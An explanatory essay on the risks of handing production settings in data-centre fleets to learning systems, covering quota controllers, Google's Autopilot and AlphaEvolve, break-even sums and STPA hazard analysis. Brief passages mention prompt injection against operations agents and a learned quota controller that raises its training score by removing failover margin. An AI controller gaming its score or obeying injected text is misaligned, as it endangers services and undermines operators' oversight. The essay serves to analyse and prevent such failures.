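# Risks of Letting Learning Systems Control Production Settings in Large Data-Centre Fleets

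## What is handed over when a learning system controls a data-centre fleet

A data-centre fleet is all the machines an organisation runs as one pool, usually across many data centres. Search engines, mail, video and rented cloud computing all run on fleets, and the largest hold millions of machines. At that size, software rather than people assigns programs to machines. Software also adjusts the cooling, shares out processor time and steers users' requests between buildings. For a long time, that software mostly followed rules written by engineers. Operators increasingly let learning systems, meaning programs whose behaviour comes at least partly from data, change the same settings while customers are using the machines.

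As Google describes its data centres, tens of machines sit in a rack, one or more rows of racks form a cluster, a building usually houses several clusters, and neighbouring buildings form a campus. In a typical year, thousands of machines fail and thousands of disks break in a single cluster. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep services working on this hardware despite the failures. The discipline arose at Google and other web companies. SREs write much of the software that operates the fleet and answer the alarm when something breaks.

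### The settings a controller can change

A production setting is any value that changes how live systems behave. Some apply to the building, such as temperature setpoints and fan speeds. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has used AI since 2021 to set how much air enters its data centres, and that this cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average at one pilot region. Meta used a simulator and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the algorithms.

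A controller can keep a site under a power cap by throttling processors, which means running them more slowly, or by shutting servers down, which saves power only after a delay. *Multi-Scale Datacenter Power Modulation* (2026) compares these options under a cap that rises and falls. Throttling alone greatly reduced service capacity whenever the cap was low. Shutdowns alone took many servers offline before the power savings took effect. A controller that combined fewer shutdowns with moderate throttling had the lowest total cost. A controller can also overclock processors, which means running them above their normal speed. This helps some programs, but it uses more power and can shorten the life of the hardware.

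Other settings control how resources are divided among programs. A quota is the amount of a resource, such as processor time, that a service may use. Job placement determines which machines run the service. At Google, each job has a resource request, for example 3 processor cores and 2 GiB of memory, and a program named Borg packs the jobs onto machines, spreading the copies of each job across more than one rack. If a task tries to use more than it requested, Borg kills and restarts it. A limit that is too low can therefore stop a service as well as slow it down.

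Traffic routing decides where users' requests go, normally to the closest data centre with spare capacity. Operators can also "drain" a cell, a group of machines, by taking it out of the load balancer. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues note in *AI in SRE* that a drain may carry little risk on an ordinary day but a high risk during a regional peak, so a reviewer cannot judge an action's effects from its name alone. Machine repair poses a similar problem. Taking one suspect machine out of service is a minor event, but a repair controller acting on a faulty health signal could remove a thousand good machines by the same procedure.

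All of these settings interact. Slowing the processors makes each request take longer, which raises the measured load and may prompt another controller to add copies of the service or send traffic elsewhere. In practice, a learning system that is given control of one setting will also affect the other controllers and be affected by them.

### How much automation a machine already carries

In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 management programs on each server in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They call these programs "agents", in the older sense of small background programs that each do one narrow task. Many of them manage virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. Several virtual machines can share a server.

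| Class | Programs | Typical work | How often they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 25 | Credentials, firewalls, system updates | Every 10 minutes to every few months |
| Services | 23 | Creating and moving virtual machines, malware scans | Seconds to minutes |
| Monitoring and logging | 18 | Processor, operating-system and network measurements | Seconds to tens of minutes |
| Watchdogs | 7 | Spotting full disks, intrusions and hardware errors | Seconds to minutes |
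| Resource control | 2 | Power capping, memory management | Seconds |
| Access | 2 | Letting engineers into the machine | Continuously, or only during incidents |

At that time none of the programs learned on the machine itself. They followed static rules of thumb or the results of analysis that engineers had done offline. Wang and colleagues judged that the monitoring, watchdog and resource-control programs, 27 in all (35%), could benefit from learning. The census is now four years old, covers one company and leaves out the central programs that manage many machines, so it probably understates the total.

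How often a new program runs and how much processor time it gets both matter when reviewing it. Resource control has only two programs, but they make a great many changes because they run every few seconds. Management programs run under tight limits (1% of the processor and 200 MB of memory for one watchdog) and at lower priority than customers' work. When the machine is busiest, a controller may get no processor time, so its last decision stays in force longer than intended.

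### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. It takes measurements (telemetry) and decides on a setting. The setting is then applied (actuation), and later measurements show the effect, giving the controller feedback for its next decision.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 services on 50,000 machines in 10 equal clusters. Every hour, a learning controller reads how much processor time each service has used and resets its quota, to free capacity that services reserve but don't use. That makes 48,000 decisions a day, or one every 1.8 seconds. Checking each for one minute would take 800 hours a day, or 100 people working eight-hour shifts. In an article published by USENIX, Google's engineers describe a real system that does this job, a "quota rightsizer" that lowers a service's quota when the service consistently uses less than it has.

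The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby set out four conditions for controlling anything, and Nancy Leveson of MIT later built them into her theory of accidents. A controller must have a goal, such as holding a temperature at its setpoint. It must also be able to act on the system, be or contain a model of the system, and be able to observe the system's state. Handing control to a learning system changes something about each of these conditions.

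Engineers have to turn the goal into a number that a program can compute. If the goal is to give every service what it needs and no more, the number might be the processor time freed minus a penalty for each service that ran short. This score can improve without the goal being better met. Wang and colleagues built an overclocking controller, SmartOverclock, that had no access to response times inside customers' virtual machines. It measured instructions per second instead, and treated a rise at higher frequency as proof that the customer benefited. They concede that this proxy is imperfect.

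The quota controller can change quotas only because someone has given it permission to. Whether that permission covers one service or 2,000 is a choice separate from how well the controller decides.

Even a crude rule such as "last week's peak plus 20%" contains a model. It assumes that the next hour will resemble last week, and an engineer can easily see that a product launch would break that assumption. A learned controller makes similar assumptions, but they are spread across fitted numbers, and nobody can identify them by reading those numbers. This deserves suspicion because, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when the controller's model of the process is wrong.

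Google's engineers found that the weakness in their rightsizer lay in how it observed usage. They had given much attention to the algorithm that adjusts quotas, but they understood less well how usage figures reached it through several data collectors and some tricky aggregation. A hazard analysis, a structured search for actions that could lead to loss, showed that if the aggregated figure was too low, the rightsizer would shrink the quota while working exactly as designed. The engineers report the same imbalance between algorithm and data path in many other systems.

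A service cannot use more than its quota, so its measured use at the limit is the same whether it needs exactly that much or twice as much. Wang and colleagues met this problem in a program that lends out idle processor cores. They discard all data from periods of full use, because a model trained on it would systematically underestimate demand. The hypothetical controller could make this error worse with each round, because its own quota cuts would affect the data it uses for its next decision.

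### Four kinds of controller

Controllers differ in how they decide, and in how far a reviewer can list their actions beforehand.

If a controller follows fixed rules, operators can in principle list all its possible responses. For example, an autoscaler, which adds and removes copies of a service as load changes, may do nothing while readings stay within a set band, and may wait for a set period before removing copies. Anyone who knows these rules can work out how it will respond to a given series of readings. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) describes such control in production as still reactive and hand-tuned, and finds that learned replacements have not reached production with noticeable impact.

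In some systems, a learned predictor estimates from past data what each candidate setting would do, and an ordinary search program picks the setting with the best estimate. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes a cooling controller of this type that Lazic, Lu and colleagues built at Google. Engineers write the bounds of the search, so they know the full range of possible settings. They do not know which setting the search will pick for given readings, though they can freeze the predictor and replay old data through it. One weakness of this design is that searching for the best estimate tends to select settings whose estimates are too optimistic.

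Some learners update themselves while running. SmartOverclock revises its policy every second and then chooses a processor frequency for the next second. It takes the choice its policy favours 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, to keep learning about the alternatives. There are only a few possible frequencies, but the policy that chooses among them keeps changing. Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can fully vet such a model in advance, because it learns from workloads that nobody has seen yet. The consequences of a random choice also depend on the setting being controlled. A pointless second of overclocking wastes a little power. If the invented quota controller also chose at random 10% of the time, it would set 4,800 random quotas a day, each lasting an hour.

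A language-model agent reads alerts, logs and instructions as text and issues commands. Google already runs such agents in production. An agent can issue any sequence of commands that its permissions allow, and a reviewer cannot list all of these sequences unless the operator restricts the agent to a fixed set of tools. Repeated tests may not show how the agent will act either. Malesevic and Heiser note in *AI in SRE* that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", so the same situation can produce different actions.

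Real systems mix these designs. A sensible reviewer classes a mixed system by the least predictable part that can change a setting.

### Read access and write access

Read access lets a program see telemetry, logs and configuration, while write access lets it change them or the systems behind them. Two of Google's agents differ in this way. AI Alert can only read, which it does to gather evidence about an alarm, and AI Operator may also act.

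Even read-only access creates overhead and risk. Wang and colleagues calculate that scanning the memory of one 16 GB virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB of telemetry a minute, and frequent scans can slow the customer's program. Logs may hold confidential material. A read-only system also influences production whenever an engineer acts on its advice, and this influence grows as engineers get used to accepting the advice. Language-model agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. With read access alone, the damage is limited to leaked data and bad advice.

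Write access removes that stop. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent working with its developer's standing credentials could bring down global serving infrastructure through a single errant prompt. They want each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and to receive only the permissions a task needs, when it needs them. Under this approach, the quota controller would be able to read usage and write quotas, but not move jobs, reroute traffic or edit the usage records it bases its decisions on.

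### Service targets, blast radius and fallback

A service level objective (SLO) is a stated target for how reliable or fast a service must be. Google's *Implementing SLOs* puts such targets at the core of site reliability engineering (SRE). A service with a 99.9% availability target over 30 days may be down for about 43 minutes in that period, an allowance engineers call the error budget. Operators can weigh the quota controller's savings against this budget. However, Google's engineers write in their USENIX article that the budget for privacy breaches and data loss is zero.

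Blast radius is how much of the system a single wrong action can harm. Google also uses the term in security for how far an attack can reach. In the invented fleet, one bad quota harms one service and whatever depends on it. A fault in the usage feed that all the decisions share could produce 2,000 bad quotas within the same hour, across all 50,000 machines. If the controller could write to only one cluster at a time, the first damage would be limited to 5,000 machines. The error rate per decision, which developers usually measure, barely reflects this difference.

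A fallback is the simpler controller or fixed setting that takes over when engineers or safeguards turn off the learned controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trial in the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the learning agent only recommended setpoints to the existing controllers and returned control to the normal operating sequence when it had no safe action. SmartOverclock returns processors to their normal frequency if no usable prediction arrives within five seconds, which only reduces their speed somewhat.

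Choosing a fallback for quotas is harder, because freezing them at their last values would keep a wrong cut in force. Restoring the older, larger quotas is safer for the services, but it works only if the capacity is still free, and the controller was meant to give that capacity to someone else. The company would have to hold some capacity in reserve and subtract that reserve from the saving.

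## Deciding whether the job needs a learning system

A company can set quotas by hand, by a fixed rule or with a learned model. A fixed rule usually costs less to build than a model, and a reviewer can check it by reading it. Anyone who proposes a learned controller should therefore compare it with the best simple rule available, and show that the extra saving outweighs the harm from any extra mistakes. Comparing it only with today's manual settings is not enough, because a simple rule might achieve most of the same gain.

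### The case against

Underwood and Ross, two engineers who ran machine-learning systems at Google, argue in *Automating Operations with ML* (2020) that most proposed uses of machine learning in running production systems are unsuitable. They found that proposals generally ignore how often the model will be wrong and whether its benefits outweigh the harm from its failures. Most proposals also have too few labelled examples to train a model. These are past cases with the right answer attached, such as an alert that an engineer has marked as a false alarm.

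A shortage of labels is easy to miss because fleets produce so much telemetry. In an earlier talk, Underwood (2019) called for thousands to millions of reliably labelled examples. By his rough numbers, a team that wants a model to catch bad software releases might make 100 to 1,000 releases a year, of which perhaps 10 to 100 are bad, and often nobody is certain which. A team diagnosing outages might have 1,000 labelled incidents a year, but 100 or fewer for each cause. Underwood advised fixing the problem at its source, for example by stopping false tickets instead of training a model to sort them, and otherwise using "the least amount of math necessary".

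Underwood and Ross (2020) judged particular applications by asking whether anyone had shown the idea working in realistic production, and whether there was enough data to beat a rule of thumb by a clear margin. They also asked whether it was practical for people to label that data, what the system would cost and how reliable it was likely to be. They drew on projects inside Google and a broad but shallow survey of the literature, so their verdicts are experienced judgement rather than measurement.

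Detecting anomalies in logs has been described as an open research topic. Large logs take a lot of computing power to process, formats differ between systems and change over time, and most unusual entries are harmless. Labelling the entries takes experts' time because only experts can tell which ones matter.

They rated alert triage, where a model decides which alerts nobody needs to look at, as difficult. A model might remove about two-thirds of the false alarms while losing few real ones, but they thought this poor value compared with the alternatives. Security was difficult too, because attackers sometimes change their methods within hours and a company may not suffer enough attacks to train a model on. Operators also wanted models to maintain alert thresholds and forecast capacity. Here too, a simple rule is more brittle than a model, but for many applications it does almost as well at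 much lower cost.

Autoscaling was the job best suited to a learning system. Demand for most services follows daily cycles, so a model can beat a simple rule by anticipating them. Labels are plentiful because monitoring already records how much each service used and whether it met its SLO. Retraining keeps the model up to date, and in many cases the savings easily cover the cost. The model still handles sudden spikes poorly when they resemble nothing in the past.

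### What has changed since 2020

The argument for automating operations with AI has only partly held up. Underwood (2022) told reliability engineers that this automation was "definitely going to happen" and urged them to shape it. By 2025 he was leading reliability at Anthropic, and he said in Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that most products built for it had not worked very well. He named autoscaling as a success but did not expect useful anomaly detection soon.

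Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google partly agree. They write that anomaly detection on ordinary telemetry has been hard because a product launch or a normal shift in traffic can look like a failure. They have made progress on labels, though. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests a record of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Each answer becomes a verified example with almost no extra effort. Google uses these examples to calibrate a larger set labelled by programs.

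They also report gains in diagnosis, an area where Underwood had seen little promise. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that automatically assemble the evidence cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. Machine-learned anomaly detection raised the number of findings on those dashboards by 195%, but that figure does not show how many were right.

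These tools advise people, so a wrong hypothesis wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. Because a wrong quota can stop a service, success in diagnosis is weak evidence for letting a learning system control a production setting. Autoscaling is much closer to the quota controller's job.

### Autopilot: how much of the gain came from learning

Google's Autopilot is similar to the invented quota controller: it limits the memory and processor time that each task in a job may use. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autopilot* that engineers set these limits badly because they fear setting them too low, so they ask for more than they need. The unused part of a limit is called slack.

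Autopilot has two main ways of choosing a limit. The simpler one, the moving window, takes a statistic of past usage, such as the peak, and gives recent usage more weight. It then adds a safety margin of 10–15% and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour, so limits rise quickly and fall slowly. Engineers fix these parameters in advance, by type of job.

The machine-learning version runs many small models that differ in how fast they discount old data and how much margin they add. Each model tries every possible limit L and picks the one with the lowest cost:

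cost(L) = w₁ × overruns(L) + w₂ × underruns(L) + w₃ × change(L)

Overruns are usage samples above the limit, underruns are samples below it, and change is 1 if the limit would move and 0 if it would stay. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much Google wants to avoid each outcome. For each job, Autopilot then follows the model with the lowest cost so far, with a penalty for switching. Job owners can understand the resulting limits, as Rzadca and colleagues required.

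This job suits learning unusually well. Once a period is over, Autopilot can calculate how well nearly every possible limit would have worked, so it doesn't need to try random limits. This calculation requires records of real demand. Google lets tasks exceed their processor limits when a machine has processor time to spare, so its records often show how much a task needed. The invented controller's records stop at the quota, so they would not show demand above it.

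Rzadca and colleagues compared memory results for four groups of 5,000 jobs over one month. A hard limit kills a task as soon as the task exceeds it, while a soft limit does so only if the machine is also running short of memory. A job-day is one job running for one day, and it counts as seriously affected in the table if at least five of the job's tasks or a seventh of them, whichever is more, were killed for lack of memory.

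| Method | Average slack | Seriously affected job-days | Memory kills per task per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, hard limit | 60% | 807 | 0.069 |
| Manual, soft limit | 46% | 994 | 0.019 |
| Moving window | 31% | 131 | 0.002 |
| Machine learning | 23% | 98 | 0.013 |

The moving window accounts for most of the improvement over manual soft limits. It reduces slack by 15 percentage points, compared with 23 for machine learning, and seriously affected job-days by 863, compared with 896. The learned version saves more memory, but it kills tasks more than six times as often as the moving window does. Rzadca and colleagues designed it to allow an occasional kill in jobs with enough other tasks to take over the work.

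Google did not assign jobs to these groups at random, and some owners may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled their jobs badly. To check for this, Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% to 20%, and wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The number of job-days with at least one out-of-memory kill fell from 348 to 48. Almost all these jobs moved straight from manual limits to the learned version, so the comparison supports automation in general but cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning.

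These results are now dated. By 2020, Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource use. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source cluster manager, modelled its own limit-setting tool on the moving window, the version of Autopilot without learning. Google later began forecasting the combined peak of all the tasks on a machine, which is usually lower than the sum of their separate peaks. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports that this raised usable processor capacity on production machines by 10–16%, compared with never promising tasks more capacity than the machine has.

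### Searching for a rule that engineers can read

Operators can also use AI to find a better rule and then run only the rule. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, language models write candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Once engineers are satisfied with a program, they deploy it as ordinary code.

DeepMind applied it to Borg, Google's job-placement program. Bad placement strands capacity: a machine may have plenty of free memory but no processor time left, so no further job fits. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that ranks the machines a job could go to, and a simulator scored the candidates on past snapshots of the fleet. The winner fits on one line:

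score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor request divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 4 GB. A machine with 4 cores and 8 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 cores and 40 GB free scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first. The last two terms penalise machines where the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. A reviewer can check these scores with a calculator and look for cases where the formula behaves badly.

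According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The same share of the invented fleet would be 350 machines. DeepMind preferred the rule to a deep reinforcement-learning policy, in which a neural network would have made the choice, because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, debug it, predict what it would do and deploy it easily. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already decided can run the job, so a poor rule would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

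Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure but gives no newer figure for Borg. It reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. A revised storage rule in Spanner, Google's distributed database, reduced excess writing by 20%. One reason for putting a learner in charge has been that people cannot keep tuning rules by hand, but that reason is weaker if a search can produce a new rule in days.

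The search will find a good program only if the score measures the right things. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, suggests scoring programs on factors such as correctness, performance and operational constraints. If the score for a quota rule rewarded only freed capacity, the search would find a rule that starves services. Scoring the rule on old usage records would also miss unmet demand. A fixed rule goes out of date as workloads change, and engineers then have to repeat the search. But they can review each new version before it runs, which nobody can do for a model that updates itself every second.

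### The break-even calculation

In Google's 2026 principles for AI in operations, Malesevic and Heiser see no need to use AI for a task that ordinary software already automates successfully, or easily could, as long as the software meets the needs of the business. They also expect a new AI system to bring at least one definite benefit, such as relieving engineers of repetitive work, preventing problems they could not prevent before, or lowering costs.

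Suppose the quota controller saves $10,000 a day and each harmful error costs $5,000. The company breaks even at two harmful errors a day, or one in every 24,000 of the controller's 48,000 daily decisions. A model that makes a harmful error once in 10,000 decisions would make 4.8 a day, costing $24,000, so the company would lose $14,000 a day by using it, even though the model is right 99.99% of the time.

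Rare disasters need a term of their own. One $10 million outage every 1,000 days costs $10,000 a day on average, which cancels the whole saving even if the controller never makes another mistake. In general:

highest tolerable error rate = (daily saving − outage cost ÷ days between outages) ÷ (decisions per day × cost per error)

If the outage happened once every 2,000 days instead, it would use up half the saving. The other half would cover one harmful error a day, or one in 48,000 decisions.

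The result depends heavily on what the controller replaces. Suppose a simple rule would already deliver $6,500 of the $10,000, roughly the share of the slack reduction over manual soft limits that Autopilot's moving window achieved. The learned part then adds only $3,500 a day. Leaving outages aside, that can justify 0.7 more harmful errors a day than the rule makes, or about one extra error in 69,000 decisions.

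The case for a learned controller is stronger when manual settings perform badly. Autopilot's test covered about 150,000 job-days per group, so the learned version seriously affected roughly one job-day in 1,500. At that rate, about 1.3 of 2,000 services would be seriously affected each day, compared with 11 to 13 at the manual groups' rates. Memory kills differ from processor shortages, and few of them may cost as much as $5,000, but a company whose manual quotas already fail that often could gain from automation even if it freed no capacity.

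The cost of running the learned system also reduces the saving. This cost includes retraining, the engineers who monitor the system and the capacity reserved for a fallback.

The outage term is the hardest to estimate, and an average error rate can obscure it by not showing whether errors happen together. Two harmful errors a day add up to 2,000 in 1,000 days, but a faulty usage feed could cause that many in an hour. Over the 1,000 days, both cases average one error in 24,000 decisions, and an estimate of $5,000 per error puts both at $10 million. The bad hour would probably cost more, because services that depend on one another would fail together.

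## Finding the unsafe actions before approval

Before they approve a controller, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a pencil-and-paper procedure, to search for conditions that would make many quotas go wrong together. The break-even calculation does not show these conditions. In STPA, analysts start from the outcomes the company cannot accept, work down to the control actions that could lead to them, and write requirements that rule those actions out. They need only a design document to begin, so they can do this before anyone has built the controller.

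STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents that Leveson developed at MIT in the early 2000s. According to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine had used STPA for years before Google first tried it in 2020.

### Outages in which every part works

Engineers usually explain an outage as a chain of events, such as a bug crashing one server, whose traffic then overloads the next. Older methods of hazard analysis follow the same logic. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects up through the system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from one bad event and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods tend to lead to the same kinds of remedy, such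 as a more reliable part, a spare, or a barrier between two events in the chain.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that these methods miss accidents in which parts that meet their specifications interact badly. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not include it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

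Under STAMP, an accident happens because the system did not enforce a constraint on its own behaviour, for example that no service may get less processor time than it needs. The reason may be an ordinary failure, such as a broken part, but it may also be a missing requirement, a wrong reading or a person who was never told something.

Klein and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a design for Google Maps. A program was to update road closures by comparing each new list of closures with the previous one and sending the differences to Maps. Suppose 25th Street first appears in the second list, but the attempt to add it to Maps fails. The third list also contains 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never tries again, and Maps sends drivers down a closed road.

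Klein and colleagues conclude that "no component failed", which is slightly overstated because one write has to fail first. But any large system occasionally loses a write, and the lasting harm comes from the design, which treats the previous list as a record of what Maps contains. The invented quota controller would have the same flaw if it treated the last quota it sent as the one in force.

### The quota rightsizer outage of 2021

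Google's quota rightsizer, the real counterpart of the invented controller, was involved in a significant outage in 2021. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe the outage in the USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*.

The rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service in Google's infrastructure and calculated a new quota from it, far below what the service was using. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the quota was wrong, but no one received a notice that the cut was pending. The cut then took effect, and the outage followed.

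The rightsizer worked as designed, so more testing of its rule would not have prevented the outage. The feedback was weak because the rightsizer received misleading usage data and the engineers received no notice of what it was going to do. Without that notice, the waiting period could only postpone the damage.

Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same outage and says the wait was 30 days. No engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming change.

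An outage in December 2020 followed a very similar course. It took down Gmail and YouTube, as Bergen and Grant (2020) reported in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*. According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, engineers had registered its User ID Service with a new quota system in October but left parts of the old one in place. The old parts reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period on enforcement expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes did not cover a single service reporting zero load. The two accounts may describe one event with different dates, or Google may have had the same kind of outage twice.

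In both accounts, the system was in a hazard state for weeks before any user noticed. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding circumstances are bad enough. An explanation based on a chain of failures has only two states, normal operation and outage, usually with a sudden change between them. A hazard state lies between the two, and while it lasts, engineers can still return the system to normal. An alert based on the critical service's SLO would probably not have fired during those weeks, because the service was still running well, but an alert for "a pending cut would leave this service short" could have fired on the first day.

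The time available to find an unsafe action depends on the controller. The hypothetical controller applies its quotas immediately, so no one has weeks to check them. Even so, a wrong quota set at 3 a.m. may do no harm until traffic rises at 8 a.m., which leaves five hours to find it.

### Applying STPA to the quota controller

Analysts begin by naming the losses. In the invented fleet, customers could be unable to use a service (L1), the company could lose customers' data (L2), or it could pay for machines it does not need (L3). Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components or causes at this stage, because doing so narrows the search. Agreeing on what the system is for may be harder. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer at Google, says in Google Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that teams often fall silent when he asks them for their system's goal.

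Next come the hazard states, each linked to the losses it could cause:

- H1: a service has less processor time than it needs to meet its SLO (L1, L2).
- H2: the quotas in a cluster add up to more than its machines can supply (L1).
- H3: services hold quota that they will not need (L3).

Leveson and Thomas say that a list of more than seven to ten hazards is probably too detailed. Each hazard should also be something the designers can control. The company cannot prevent a sudden surge of customers, but it can avoid quotas that are too small for one. "The usage feed is wrong" does not belong on the list either, because it is a cause of H1, and analysts look for causes later.

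Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes the constraint that every service must have the processor time it needs. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when prevention fails. If a service does run short, someone or something must detect this and limit the loss.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. People appear in it as controllers alongside the software. A typical structure for a Google system has 10–15 boxes, Holthaus reports, although one real analysis used only four and immediately exposed missing feedback between two controllers. The quota controller's structure fits in a table:

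| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | The quota controller's model | Retrain it, change its score, release a new version | Test results, harm from past quotas |
| On-call engineers | The quota controller | Pause it, cancel a cut, restore a quota | Notice of large cuts, list of services near their limits |
| Quota controller | The quota system | Raise or lower a quota | Processor time each service used and needed |
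| Quota system | Services on the machines | Enforce the quota | The limit in force on each machine |

The analysts check whether the feedback listed in each entry of the last column exists and reaches the controller. In Google's 2021 system, they would have found that the notice to the on-call engineers was missing.

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Lowering a quota is harmless when a service has plenty to spare, and dangerous an hour before a product launch. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach a fixed sentence pattern that names the controller, the action, the context and the hazard. Analysts complete it for each of four types: the controller does not provide a needed action, provides a harmful one, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Applied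 to the invented fleet, this gives, among others:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The quota controller does not raise a quota when the service will need more before the next hourly run | H1 | A service that stays at its limit for five minutes must get more quota without waiting for the hourly run |
| Not provided | On-call engineers do not cancel a cut that would leave a service short | H1 | The service's owner must confirm any cut of more than 20% before it takes effect |
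| Provided | The quota controller lowers a quota below what the service needs | H1 | The controller must not cut a quota when the usage reading is missing, zero or level with the quota |
| Wrong time or order | The quota controller raises one service's quota before another service's cut has freed the capacity | H2 | The quota system must confirm that capacity is free before it grants a raise |
| Too short or too long | The quota controller keeps a night-time quota in force after the morning's traffic has begun | H1 | A cut must lapse after 90 minutes unless a fresh reading supports it |

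The thresholds are invented, and engineers would have to derive real ones from how fast demand rises and how long a service can tolerate a shortage. They would also have to check that people can carry out the requirements. If 1% of the 48,000 daily decisions were cuts of more than 20%, owners would receive 480 approval requests a day, or about one for each service every four days. At ten times that rate, owners would probably approve the cuts without reviewing them.

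Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about by examining each part of the control loop: the controller's decision, its feedback, the path its command takes, and the system that receives the command. For example, a service that needs more quota might not get it because the controller has a correct reading but its model treats the rise in demand as a brief spike. The reading might also fail to show the need, since measured use cannot exceed the quota. The controller might send a command to raise the quota that never arrives because a freeze on production changes blocks it. Or the quota system might receive the command but be unable to grant the increase because the cluster has no free capacity.

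If the command is blocked or cannot be granted, the service still runs short of resources even though the model made the right decision, so no test of the model's accuracy would find these cases. Safety features can cause them too. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, an engineer orders a return to an older software version, but the deployment system blocks it because someone applied an emergency fix by hand and production no longer matches the system's records. The system is designed not to overwrite such fixes.

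Each scenario leads to a more specific requirement than the unsafe action alone. For example, the controller must treat a reading equal to the quota as a sign of unmet demand, and a blocked quota increase must alert an engineer. Thomas developed this way of building scenarios partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps (*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, 2025). The five rows above call for at least 20 scenarios, because each row needs one for each of the four parts of the loop. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the system well can see that an analysis is incomplete if one of its unsafe actions has no scenario about feedback.

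### What changes when the controller learns

Analysts need to know how a controller decides before they can explain why it might decide wrongly. Thomas and colleagues' prompts include an unfinished sentence of the form "if this is true, the controller may select that action". An engineer who wrote a fixed rule can complete it. Holthaus says that scenarios can narrow a search from millions of lines of code to the few hundred where the software makes the dangerous decision. No engineer can point to such lines in a learned controller.

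The rest of the analysis is mostly unaffected, because the usage feed, the command path and the quota system are still ordinary software. To be safe, engineers should assume that the model may choose any quota its permissions allow, whatever the readings, and enforce the requirements in separate code. Training the model not to cut a quota when the reading is zero, for example, doesn't guarantee that it never will.

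Retraining makes part of the analysis out of date. The losses, the hazards and most of the unsafe actions stay the same, because they do not depend on how the controller decides. Analysts have to redo any argument based on how the previous model behaved in tests. If the new version reads an additional measurement, such as response times, they also have to examine the new feedback path. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* presents a 2025 software tool that stores the results of an analysis as code, links each software component to its requirements and keeps both under version control. With such links, engineers changing the quota model could see which requirements to check again before release.

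The score used in training can create a hazard by rewarding the removal of safety margin. Suppose a service runs in all 10 clusters and peaks at 90 processor cores in each. If one cluster fails, the other nine must take over its traffic, and each then needs 100 cores. In months without a failure, the service never uses the extra 10 cores in each cluster. If the score rewards freed processor time and penalises only observed shortages, a model that cuts the quota to 92 therefore scores better than one that leaves it at 100.

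The same happens with every other service that has a similar margin. Savings rise and no service runs short, but the fleet can no longer survive the loss of a cluster. A year could pass before one fails. More data from quiet months would only train the model further towards the smaller quota. The company has to decide on the margin separately and make it a requirement, in this case by setting every quota to at least the normal peak plus about 11%.

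### What the analysis costs and what it misses

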